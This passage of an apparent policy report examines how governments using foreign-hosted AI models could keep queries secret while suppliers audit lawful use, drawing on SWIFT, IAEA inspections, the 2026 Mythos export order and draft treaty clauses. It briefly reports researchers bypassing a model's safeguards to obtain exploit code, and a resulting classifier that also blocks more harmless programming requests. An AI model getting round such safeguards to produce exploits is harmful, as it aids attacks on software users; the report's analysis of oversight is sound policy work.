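SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment messages between banks. The US Treasury began demanding SWIFT's records shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Chavez recounts that allied governments compelled changes after the New York Times disclosed the programme in 2006. In 2010 SWIFT stopped keeping copies of all its messages in the United States, and the US government needed Europe's consent to keep using the messages stored in the EU. The European Union's *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (2010) created two sets of checks.

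Europol, the EU's police agency, receives a copy of each Treasury request. It checks that the request explains why the data are necessary, asks for as little as possible and leaves out payments within the Single Euro Payments Area. SWIFT does not have to hand over the data until Europol confirms that the request meets these conditions. Treasury analysts may then search the data for a person if they have reason to link that person to terrorism, and they must log the reason. Independent overseers can watch the searches as they happen and block any that break the rules. SWIFT appoints three of them full-time, and the European Commission appoints another, who needs US approval and a US security clearance.

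The overseers appear to provide real scrutiny. According to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), they checked all 29,807 searches made between December 2018 and November 2021, questioned 697 and blocked 114 as too broad. They finished each check within one working day, and the Treasury shared no results before then. The EU's review team examined 20 searches and found no breach, although it could not see some classified details. In *On the joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), the Commission said it was "overall satisfied" but asked the Treasury to explain better why its requests were as narrow as possible.

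Europol has been a weaker check. In 2011 its own supervisory body found the American requests "too general and abstract" to assess properly, yet Europol had approved every one (Statewatch, *EU-USA SWIFT deal*, 2011). Inspectors from the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2019), found that Europol managed its checks well overall. But Europol relied on the Treasury's word about an annual analysis it had not seen. Nobody verified that Europol and SWIFT had received the same request, though they could have done so by comparing hashes of the two documents. Europol also benefits from the programme it checks, since almost half of the leads go to Europol and the member states.

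In October 2013 the European Parliament voted 280 to 254 to ask for the agreement's suspension, after leaked documents suggested that the US National Security Agency had direct access to payment data. The Parliament's *Resolution on the suspension of the TFTP agreement* (2013) called for an on-site technical investigation and deplored that no member state had asked for one. The agreement stayed in force. Its overseers could block a search on the Treasury's system, but they could not see data that another agency might take by a different route. An auditor of AI queries would also be unable to see queries that an agency obtained outside the audited system.

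A year later the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, tried to read a report by Europol's supervisory body on how Europol was carrying out the agreement. The United States vetoed this, although the report was an EU document and the Ombudsman had a legal duty to keep it confidential. Its power to do so came from technical rules that the Commission had negotiated without submitting them to the Parliament or the member states' governments for approval. A recipient state could likewise unintentionally give a supplier or the supplier's government control over what an auditor may report.

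The power to block a search would transfer well to AI. A supplier's investigator could be required to give a reason before opening a flagged query, and an overseer from the recipient state could refuse the request. But the Treasury holds the European data and reads what its searches return, so the SWIFT arrangement would fail the recipient's test even with perfect overseers. The arrangement also works for SWIFT data because both sides want to catch terrorists. If the suspect were the recipient government, its overseer might block the search that would expose it.

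The workload would also be heavier. At about 1,009 alerts a day, the hypothetical government would produce as many alerts in a month as the number of searches the SWIFT overseers checked in three years. It is also much harder to judge a virologist's research than to judge whether an analyst has given a good reason for a search.

### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects governments that may be breaking the rules. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check it. The agency's model agreement with these states lets it request only the minimum information it needs about a facility. If a state considers a design especially sensitive, inspectors can study it on the state's premises without taking a copy. The state must also consent to each inspector, though the agency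 can refer repeated refusals that obstruct inspections to its board. The agency must protect the commercial and industrial secrets it learns.

Annual inspections of declared sites in Iraq almost entirely missed a large weapons programme that inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Checking only what a state declares was not enough, so the IAEA's members responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Sweden and 12 other EU countries signed the IAEA's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement* in 1998.

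The protocol lets a state ask for managed access, under which it may restrict what inspectors see to protect secrets, for example by covering a machine or switching off computer screens. The restrictions must still allow the agency to establish that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The United States, as a recognised nuclear power, does not have to accept full safeguards. According to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021), the US version of the protocol excludes activities of direct national security significance and lets the country decide when and where to use managed access. Many defence ministries would want the same national security exemption for their queries, but it would cover much of what a supplier most wants to check.

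Inspectors may not use the protocol to verify everything a state declares "mechanistically or systematically", a phrase quoted in PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, a US government laboratory's training material. They choose where to look, and a reviewer of AI queries could do the same. For example, on a day with 1,009 alerts, 9 of them real, software in the TEE could pick 50 alerts at random for review.

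- Chance of picking at least one real alert in a day: about 37 per cent
- Chance over a week of similar days: 1 − 0.63⁷, or about 96 per cent

Reviewing 50 alerts at five minutes each would take about four hours. Reviewers would read roughly 18,000 lawful queries a year instead of 365,000. They would probably catch a project that repeatedly set off the classifier, provided they recognised what they were reading. If a careful project caused only one alert, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that nobody read it.

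Governments have also had reason to fear inspectors. In 1999 US officials acknowledged that American spies had worked under cover in the United Nations teams that searched Iraq for weapons. Those teams belonged to a separate UN commission but had worked alongside the IAEA. Iranian officials have accused the IAEA itself, without proving it, of letting hostile intelligence services obtain the names of nuclear scientists, some of whom were later assassinated.

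The right to refuse inspectors offers some protection against spies, but a state can abuse it. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said this removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. A government that wanted to hide a biological weapons project from an AI auditor could similarly reject every reviewer who understood virology.

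The comparison with nuclear inspections fails mainly because uranium is a physical material. An inspector can weigh it, seal its container or find traces of it on a cloth wiped across a bench, all without learning how the state's reactor works. A query has no comparable trace that an inspector could measure without learning what the query says. If the ministry blacked out the sensitive part of the scientist's question, it would probably remove the part that showed whether the question was lawful. An inspector who reads a query also leaves with whatever they remember of it.

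### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, is the most detailed proposal for checking compliance with AI agreements. It draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and covers uses of thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to check that a state's declared uses follow the rules and that it has no undeclared uses, for example in a hidden data centre.

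Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips run. Devices outside the chips could copy the data passing between them, and other devices could measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff.

The two sides would inspect and guard a small group of computers together, and the recorded data would stay there to protect secrets. These computers could repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results. If the operator had declared the approved model but run a different one, the results would not match. The power measurements would help show whether the declared work accounted for everything the chips had done. Inspectors would learn whether the declaration was true without seeing the model or the data.

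For hosted government AI, this would mainly help with the first job. It could confirm that every machine ran the agreed model and classifier, while relying less on the chip makers' attestations. It could also reveal a second, unmonitored copy of the model if that copy used enough chips. But it would not reveal a small weapons project, because repeating the queries would show only that the model had answered them as recorded.

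Baker and colleagues judged that whistleblower programmes and interviews could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, although their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. States could probably get round the technical methods until research made substantial progress, because many of the devices did not yet exist or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification can leak secrets and concentrate power. Where a monitoring device can also shut a system down, they suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

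### Who could do each job?

An auditor has to be independent of both sides, beyond the reach of foreign legal orders and skilled enough to understand what it finds. None of the obvious candidates does well on all three.

| Candidate | Independence | Exposure to foreign legal orders | Technical skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm | Depends on who pays and who can dismiss it | High where it has offices or staff | High for code, lower for secret government work |
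| Neutral state | Good on paper, but it may have hidden ties | Its own courts and agencies could demand the files | Varies, and few small states have enough specialists |
| Joint committee | Balanced, but either side can block a decision | Members remain subject to their own governments | High if both sides send experts |
| International body | Good if no member dominates it | Low if a treaty protects its staff and files | Someone would have to build it |
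| Cleared nationals of the recipient | Weak if they answer to the ministry they check | Low if they and the files stay at home | Varies by country |

Private firms are well suited to the code check. The supplier and the recipient could each choose one, preferably from different countries, and both firms would have to sign each update. Neither firm would see queries, so a court order against one of them could not expose any. Sharing the choice would also avoid the weakness of Microsoft's outside review, in which Microsoft itself hired the investigators.

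An auditor from a neutral state would not necessarily be independent. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, many of which trusted it partly because Switzerland was neutral. The US Central Intelligence Agency and West German intelligence secretly owned the company from 1970 and rigged its machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known of the foreign involvement since 1993.

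An international body could offer better legal protection, because treaties can make its files and staff immune from national courts. It would still employ foreigners, so it could not read a ministry's queries without failing the recipient's test. The supplier's members on a joint committee would also fail that test if they read the queries.

That leaves the recipient's own nationals to review flagged queries. To make them credible, the supplier could reverse the SWIFT rule and require its own approval for each appointment. The reviewers should answer to a court or parliament, and neither side should be able to dismiss one alone. One model is the Swedish inspectorate that checks the country's signals intelligence agency. The inspectorate's chair must be a current or former judge. The reviewers would tell the supplier only whether they had found a serious breach. National law would have to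 allow this, because otherwise a reviewer who reported a secret weapons project to an American company might go to prison.

A mixed team should investigate an accusation. The cleared nationals could read the queries and check them against the stored hashes. The foreign specialists would not see the queries, but they could ask the cleared nationals whether the scientist had tried to predict a mutation or produce one, and visit the laboratory under managed access to check whether its equipment was consistent with the answer.

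These safeguards require institutions that can defy the government. In a country where the ruler can dismiss judges or imprison reviewers, a supplier has little reason to believe a report that finds no violations. Foreign reviewers would be more credible there, but such a government would have the most reason to keep them out.

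## What terms have governments obtained so far?

The European Union spent about five months trying to get its cybersecurity agency access to Claude Mythos, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. The agency got an older version, on terms that neither side has published. Partway through the negotiations, the US government barred all foreigners from using the newest versions. The United Arab Emirates has negotiated for much more, including whole data centres, but its terms are also largely secret.

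### The EU's cybersecurity agency and Mythos

Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, most of them American, because it was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*, the model found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws in its first month, including some in software that European banks and governments use. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access, and European Commission officials flew to San Francisco to press for it.

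Around the start of June, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model, but the two sides still had to agree on conditions. Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, quotes a source close to the talks who wanted a framework for "secure access" first. heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* cites a Financial Times report that the two sides were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

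ENISA had good reason to care about this. Mythos has to read a program's code to search it for flaws, and it may need to log in to a network and run commands there to test it. The queries would describe systems that Europe badly needs to protect, and the answers would list ways to break into them. Anthropic would have stored both under its 30-day retention rule.

The US order of 12 June then interrupted the talks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the EU lost its access days after Anthropic offered it. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, also reports that ENISA was cut off, while the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept access to the April preview version. But ENISA probably did not have working access yet. An ENISA source had called the offer unconfirmed, and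 on 16 June Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that the EU was still seeking access.

On 10 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The agency did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* cites an insider who said Britain's AI Security Institute had not received it either. Anthropic declined to comment, so most published information about the conditions comes from unnamed sources or journalists' own reasoning.

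| Term | What is known | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Mythos 5 | ENISA may test it | Commission spokesperson |
| Access to Mythos 5.1 | Not included as of September | Commission spokesperson, quoted by Techzine |
| Permitted purposes | Defensive use only | Techzine, which names no source |
| Anthropic's reach into EU systems | Under negotiation in June; outcome undisclosed | Unnamed people cited by the Financial Times |
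| Sharing findings with member states | Possibly restricted | The Next Web's guess at the sticking points |
| Who can read ENISA's queries | Undisclosed | None |

Regnier said that OpenAI had already given ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. He did not describe the terms, so nobody outside the talks can tell whether OpenAI also offered better confidentiality. This access does not guarantee that ENISA will get the next model. In June, OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the US government's request.

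The EU's AI Act may have helped the Commission in the later talks. Since 2 August, the Act has allowed the Commission to demand access to AI models and compel companies to reduce the risks. The Next Web wrote in June that it saw no way for the Act to force an American company to share its most powerful model. A regulator that can examine a model for dangers does not gain the right to use it every day to repair hospital software, which is closer to what European governments wanted.

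The Commission and ENISA are also working on a European plan for structured access to advanced models. It includes a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026. The platform could settle part of the dispute over Anthropic's reach, since ENISA could use it to test copies of important software without letting the model into live networks. But the model would still have to read the copies, and if it ran on the supplier's computers, the supplier's software would read them too.

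### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with stronger safeguards, on 9 June. Three days later it received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before the company could give either model to any foreigner anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

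Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company that it needs a licence for something the published export rules do not restrict. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that covers the risk of American goods or technology reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

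Mayer Brown considers the department's use of these powers unprecedented in several respects:

- It apparently treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas an earlier rule covered only model weights.
- It treated remote use of a model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands.
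- It applied a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to every foreign person, including those in allied states.

Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had skipped the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 law requires. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

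This procedure gives a foreign ministry almost nothing to rely on. The government writes to the supplier, not the customer, and can do so without warning or a published standard. A ministry could have obeyed every use restriction and still lost the service that evening, because the order concerned the model's capabilities and the customers' nationality, not their conduct.

Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order therefore hurt American customers too, which probably added to the pressure to end it. Foreign governments should not count on that happening again. A supplier already knows that a ministry with its own contract is foreign, and once it can also check the nationality of its other customers, Washington could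 cut off foreigners without hurting Americans.

The two sides still disagree about whether the order was justified. It followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models, including older and weaker ones of its own, and found they could do the same. The administration maintained the company had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks.

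### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use it again. Chatham House notes that all the listed organisations were American. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

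Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 was initially available only to the approved American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed further partners. ENISA's long wait therefore continued after the legal ban ended.

In return for the US lifting restrictions on its advanced AI models, Anthropic had to promise to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the US government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

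The duty to report malicious activity could affect foreign governments that were not party to the agreement. In its own list of commitments, Anthropic also says it will notify US officials of significant misuse patterns and show them its threat intelligence reports before publication. Neither published version of the commitments exempts foreign government customers. If ENISA asked Mythos to break into a copy of a power company's network to test its security, and Anthropic's investigators mistook this for preparation for an attack, Anthropic might report it to US officials without a court order. ENISA's unpublished terms may prevent this, but a recipient state would be unwise to assume so.

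Foreign customers also got back a slightly different product. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked more of the harmless requests made during ordinary programming. Anthropic and the US government decided on this trade-off between themselves, and a European agency that used Fable 5 to repair its software had to accept it.

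### "Trusted partners" at the G7

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, while the ban was in force. Diplomats discussed a scheme under which "trusted partners" could use the restricted American models, and some of them raised it with Lutnick at the opening dinner. Reuters' sources said the partners might be countries or companies. If Washington approved only companies, a French bank could have access while the French cybersecurity agency did not.

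Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, reports that French president Emmanuel Macron expected progress within weeks. Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared Washington could shut it off at any moment. But no access scheme emerged from the summit. Macron listed nine joint statements at his closing press conference, none mainly about AI (Macron, 2026, *G7*, transcript). He also announced further work on a "platform for discussion and cooperation" on frontier models among democracies, with a ministers' meeting planned for September.

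According to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026), the leaders agreed to share data and develop common standards for evaluating AI models, and to use an existing group of cyber experts to exchange information. These promises might help governments understand a model's dangers, but they do not entitle anyone to use it.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June uses "trusted partners" in a second sense. It set up a voluntary scheme in which companies show new models to the government up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. Kessler warned that the government had other ways to limit a model's spread if companies did not take part. A foreign government that wants early access to a model therefore needs the goodwill of both the supplier and Washington.

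The EU also made a concession in late June, when it joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains and critical minerals. At the time, the White House was still restricting Europeans' access to advanced models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) quotes an EU official who ruled out bargaining over Europe's own legislation. The EU has not said that it joined in exchange for access, and no guarantee of access has appeared.

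### The prosecutor's email account

The International Criminal Court had already seen the risk of depending on an American supplier. The United States sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

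Accounts differ on who disconnected Khan. Early reports held Microsoft responsible. The company replied that it had never stopped serving the court as a whole and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to his disconnection. Microsoft later told the British Parliament that the court had made the decision, in testimony that it then corrected. If Microsoft did threaten to end service to the whole court, the court made the final decision but had little choice.

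The case shows a gap in Microsoft's promise to contest orders to suspend its European services. Once US sanctions on a person take effect, American companies are forbidden to serve that person, so there may be no separate order to contest. A supplier that persuades the customer to close the account can also say that it did not suspend the service.

The court lost email, which is easier to replace than a research tool such as a frontier AI model. In October 2025 the court was reported to be leaving Microsoft's office software for openDesk, a German open-source alternative. A security agency that lost Mythos in June 2026 could not have found an equivalent so easily.

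### Microsoft, G42 and the United Arab Emirates

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the Emirates' national security adviser. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. After consulting the US and Emirati governments, the two companies also signed a contract that they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, although it was not a treaty between states.

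Microsoft and G42 described the agreement only in general terms. They promised to follow American and international rules on trade, security and the responsible use of AI. G42 had reportedly agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Microsoft said that if G42 broke its obligations, it could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than rely on Emirati courts. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that a later phase might move model weights to the Emirates, with US approval.

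The public description does not list forbidden uses or name an auditor, and it gives little detail about what Microsoft may see when Emirati agencies use its services. Penalties enforceable abroad are an improvement on a bare promise, because G42 has money and business interests outside the Emirates. But Microsoft would first have to discover a violation, which arbitrators in London cannot do for it. As an investor with a seat on G42's board, Microsoft may learn more than an ordinary supplier would, but it also has more to lose from making an accusation.

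The two governments went further in May 2025, announcing an AI partnership during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. It centred on a planned five-gigawatt data centre campus, which G42 would build and American companies would operate. The Emirates committed to align its national security rules with American ones, prevent the diversion of American technology and invest in US data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. OpenAI and several partners later announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project on the campus.

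These security duties mainly serve to keep American chips and technology away from China. They control who gets the equipment, and an inspector can check compliance by counting chips and examining customer lists. They do much less to control whether an Emirati agency uses a model for mass surveillance. Under the published arrangements, suppliers seem to have only their ordinary use restrictions, and whatever monitoring those allow, to limit such use.

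The Emirates did not get a firm guarantee of supply either. Press reports in 2025 mentioned up to 500,000 advanced NVIDIA chips a year, but each export still needed American permission. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. A licence allows an American company to sell but does not require it to, and a later administration can refuse further licences.

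Two years of negotiations and very large investments did not win the Emirates an exemption from the order of June 2026. The ban applied to every destination worldwide, and the organisations exempted on 26 June were American. On 2 July the Emirates' assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that strategic partners should be included in decisions about such controls, rather than "having something that gets imposed".

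### What recipients gained and gave up

| Recipient | Access | Confidentiality | Protection from cutoff | Concessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, through ENISA | Mythos 5 for testing; OpenAI's latest models as of September | No published terms | None published | Reportedly, defensive use only |
| Non-US members of the G7 | Talks about a scheme | Not part of the published commitments | None | No specific concession announced |
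| United Arab Emirates | Advanced chips, Microsoft's cloud and American-run data centres | No published terms | Export licences that Washington controls | Chinese equipment, closer alignment with US security rules and investment in the United States |

Recipient governments have obtained their best terms on access, especially when they had something to offer. The Emirates had money, energy and land. The EU had a large market and, from August, stronger powers over AI companies. A small country with none of these would probably have to accept standard terms, unless it could negotiate as part of a larger group.

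Governments seem to have put access ahead of confidentiality. This is understandable for a government without access, since it has no queries to protect. But the best time to ask for protection is before its officials depend on the model and while the supplier still wants the contract. The reported dispute over Anthropic's access to EU systems suggests that ENISA did at least raise confidentiality. It may have obtained more than anyone has disclosed, since a security agency has reasons not to publish exactly how it guards its code.

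When terms are secret, other governments cannot ask for protections they do not know exist, and parliaments cannot judge whether their ministers gave away too much. The Emirates' agreement may contain detailed rules on security and audits, but its secrecy makes it hard to use as a model.

None of the published terms would have prevented the June cutoff. Even under the strictest supply guarantee, Anthropic would have had to obey the US government's order. The supplier can promise to challenge such an order in court, give notice where the law allows and compensate its customers, but only the US government can promise not to issue one.

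The US government might give some assurance if the damage to exports became large enough. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the June cutoff with the Snowden leaks of 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary. Foreign customers began looking for alternatives to American technology after the leaks. Following months of scandal, the Obama administration declassified documents and added safeguards for foreigners, though Kerry acknowledges that the distrust endured. The June cutoff ended after 18 days, which may have been too soon for lost sales to change American policy.

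## What would a treaty clause have to say?

A treaty is the strongest promise a supplier state could make not to cut off a model or order the model's supplier to hand over queries. Published proposals for AI treaties cover who should get access in much more detail than what recipients may do with that access or who may read their queries. Older agreements on nuclear technology, exported arms and embassy papers deal with similar problems, so drafters can borrow useful wording from them and learn where such promises tend to fail.

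### Access in the published proposals

Article VII of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have states promise to work in good faith to spread the benefits of safe AI around the world, but it does not mention access to particular models, forbidden uses or secrecy. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them. The Collaborative might become a channel for legitimate access to powerful systems.

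In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) imagines the United States and its allies training a model together. Members could send queries to a central service, or the partnership could deliver the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country. He compares delivering the weights to shipping enriched uranium to power stations, and inspectors would check that nobody copies the model or retrains it to be dangerous. Those checks would not catch a ministry that used the unaltered model for a forbidden purpose. The central service would do little to keep members' queries secret, because the partnership's computers would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies.

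*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) warns that the states behind the leading models could copy sensitive data or cut off access. It calls for mid-sized powers to develop a model of their own, with guaranteed access for members. The founders would decide later whether to license the model, run it centrally or publish it, and that decision would largely determine who could read a member's queries.

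*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty to stop the development of AI capable of destroying humanity. One aim in its preamble is to preserve access to AI's benefits, but Article XIII gives states no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Article X could make queries less secret, because it protects each state's own intelligence gathering to check compliance, including cyber and signals intelligence, and forbids deliberate concealment that impedes it. The treaty's technical body would also pass everything it learned to the United States and China. A treaty on government use of AI that borrowed this language would need to say that encrypting queries does not count as concealment.

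Other proposals treat access as an incentive. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), sharing AI resources could encourage states without leading AI companies to join a treaty. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines access with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) suggests making access depend on compliance with safety rules, but warns that powerful states could also use conditional access for coercion. Any clause would face two obstacles identified in *Treaty-Following AI*. Monitoring how states use AI is intrusive, and promises to share benefits need enforcement long after the treaty is signed.

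### Forbidden uses

The US Atomic Energy Act requires most countries that receive American nuclear material or technology to guarantee that they will not use it for nuclear explosives, research on them or "any other military purpose". Earlier promises were vaguer. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor and called it a peaceful explosion. Congress tightened the law in 1978.

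A clause on AI should likewise name forbidden activities and not rely on words such as "peaceful" or "lawful". It also has to allow legitimate work, such as developing vaccines for soldiers. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 offers a model, because it bans biological agents "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", which leaves room for vaccine research. However, the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. A rule based on purpose therefore needs a way to investigate what the work is for.

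A workable rule might read:

> The recipient shall not use a covered model to develop or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons; to attack people without human approval of the target; to monitor a population without individual grounds and independent authorisation; or to enter or damage computers in another country without that country's consent. Work to prevent disease or to defend against these weapons does not breach this rule.

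The rule on computers determines whose permission is needed. The recipient's security agency could scan hospitals in its own country under national law, but it would need another government's consent to disable a criminal server in that government's country. The list of restrictions is short because there must be a way to detect violations of each one. It should also replace the supplier's public list for covered users, so that the company could not add a restriction by updating its website. A recipient could ask the supplier state to accept the same limits when the supplier state uses the model against the recipient's population. The American companies' published limits on surveillance do not clearly protect that population.

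### Covered ministries and workloads

An annex would list the ministries that may use the model and what each may use it for. Each ministry would have its own accounts and encryption keys, so that a dispute about one laboratory would not affect the tax office. The recipient state could add a civilian department by giving notice, but would need the supplier state's agreement to add a military or intelligence body.

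Chavez would offer American assurances only to allies and trusted partners that keep reciprocal security commitments. Within those countries, he would protect only systems whose failure would harm the public, such as health care and critical infrastructure, rather than every account. These limits make the promise easier for Washington to accept, but they also exclude states on poor terms with the United States, which have the most to fear from American intelligence.

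### A promise not to compel or collect

The supplier state's promise has to cover every legal and secret route to the text:

> The supplier state shall not order, ask or help anyone to disclose the content of covered queries, and shall not collect that content by any other means. This rule applies to the supplier, its contractors and the makers of its hardware.

The word "ask" covers voluntary reports, such as the reports of malicious activity that Anthropic promised the US government. The word "help" would stop an agency from assisting an ally that collected the queries. The mention of hardware makers covers false attestations.

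In the United States, this promise would also need a statute. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that American courts cannot enforce some treaties until Congress passes a law to implement them. Within US law, a later act of Congress also overrides an earlier treaty. The treaty should therefore require the United States to pass a law that exempts covered queries from the Stored Communications Act and FISA, and restricts what its agencies may collect abroad on their own.

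Diplomatic law already protects some government papers. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, the archives of an embassy are "inviolable at any time and wherever they may be", so the host country may not seize or search them, even outside the building. If the Swedish embassy in Washington stored its queries on an American company's server, encrypted with its own key, Sweden could argue that they were part of the embassy's archives.

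That argument is weaker when the company has to read the query to answer it. In the late 1980s, Britain's highest court held that papers the International Tin Council had given to outsiders no longer counted as part of its archives, which had the same protection as an embassy's. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court allowed the use of a leaked American cable, partly because nobody had shown that the copy came from the London embassy's files. An AI supplier could argue that, unlike an ordinary outsider, it held the text only as the embassy's agent, but a ministry would not want to depend on winning that point.

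A case before the International Court of Justice raised the question of whether a state's papers are inviolable when a private party holds them. In December 2013 Australian intelligence officers seized documents from the Canberra office of a lawyer who represented Timor-Leste in a dispute over a gas treaty with Australia. Timor-Leste argued that the documents belonged to it and were inviolable. The court ordered Australia to keep them sealed and not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. Australia later returned the documents, and the case ended before the court ruled on inviolability.

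A health ministry has a weaker claim to inviolability than an embassy, because the Vienna Convention protects missions abroad, not government departments at home. The clause should therefore state that covered queries are inviolable on any machine, as Estonia and Luxembourg did for Estonia's data embassy. It should also explicitly forbid interception, because diplomatic inviolability has not stopped spying on diplomats. In 2013 Der Spiegel reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had bugged the European Union's offices in Washington.

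Chavez proposes a more modest limit. In criminal cases, American investigators would normally ask a foreign public body for its data directly or go through its government, and the body would be notified and could object. Investigators would have to justify going to the supplier instead. For Section 702 surveillance, he would turn the safeguards in Executive Order 14086 into a statute so that a new president could not repeal them alone. But those safeguards allow the United States to collect intelligence on foreign governments, and Chavez defers the question of collection outside Section 702. His plan would make disclosure rarer and easier to contest, but it would not pass the recipient's test.

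### The technical annex and the permitted signal

The treaty should require that only the recipient's authorised officials and reviewers can read covered queries. An annex would specify the technical means, for example trusted execution environments, keys that the two countries hold jointly, and an operator outside the supplier state. Technology changes faster than treaties, so a joint committee should be able to amend the annex. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments.

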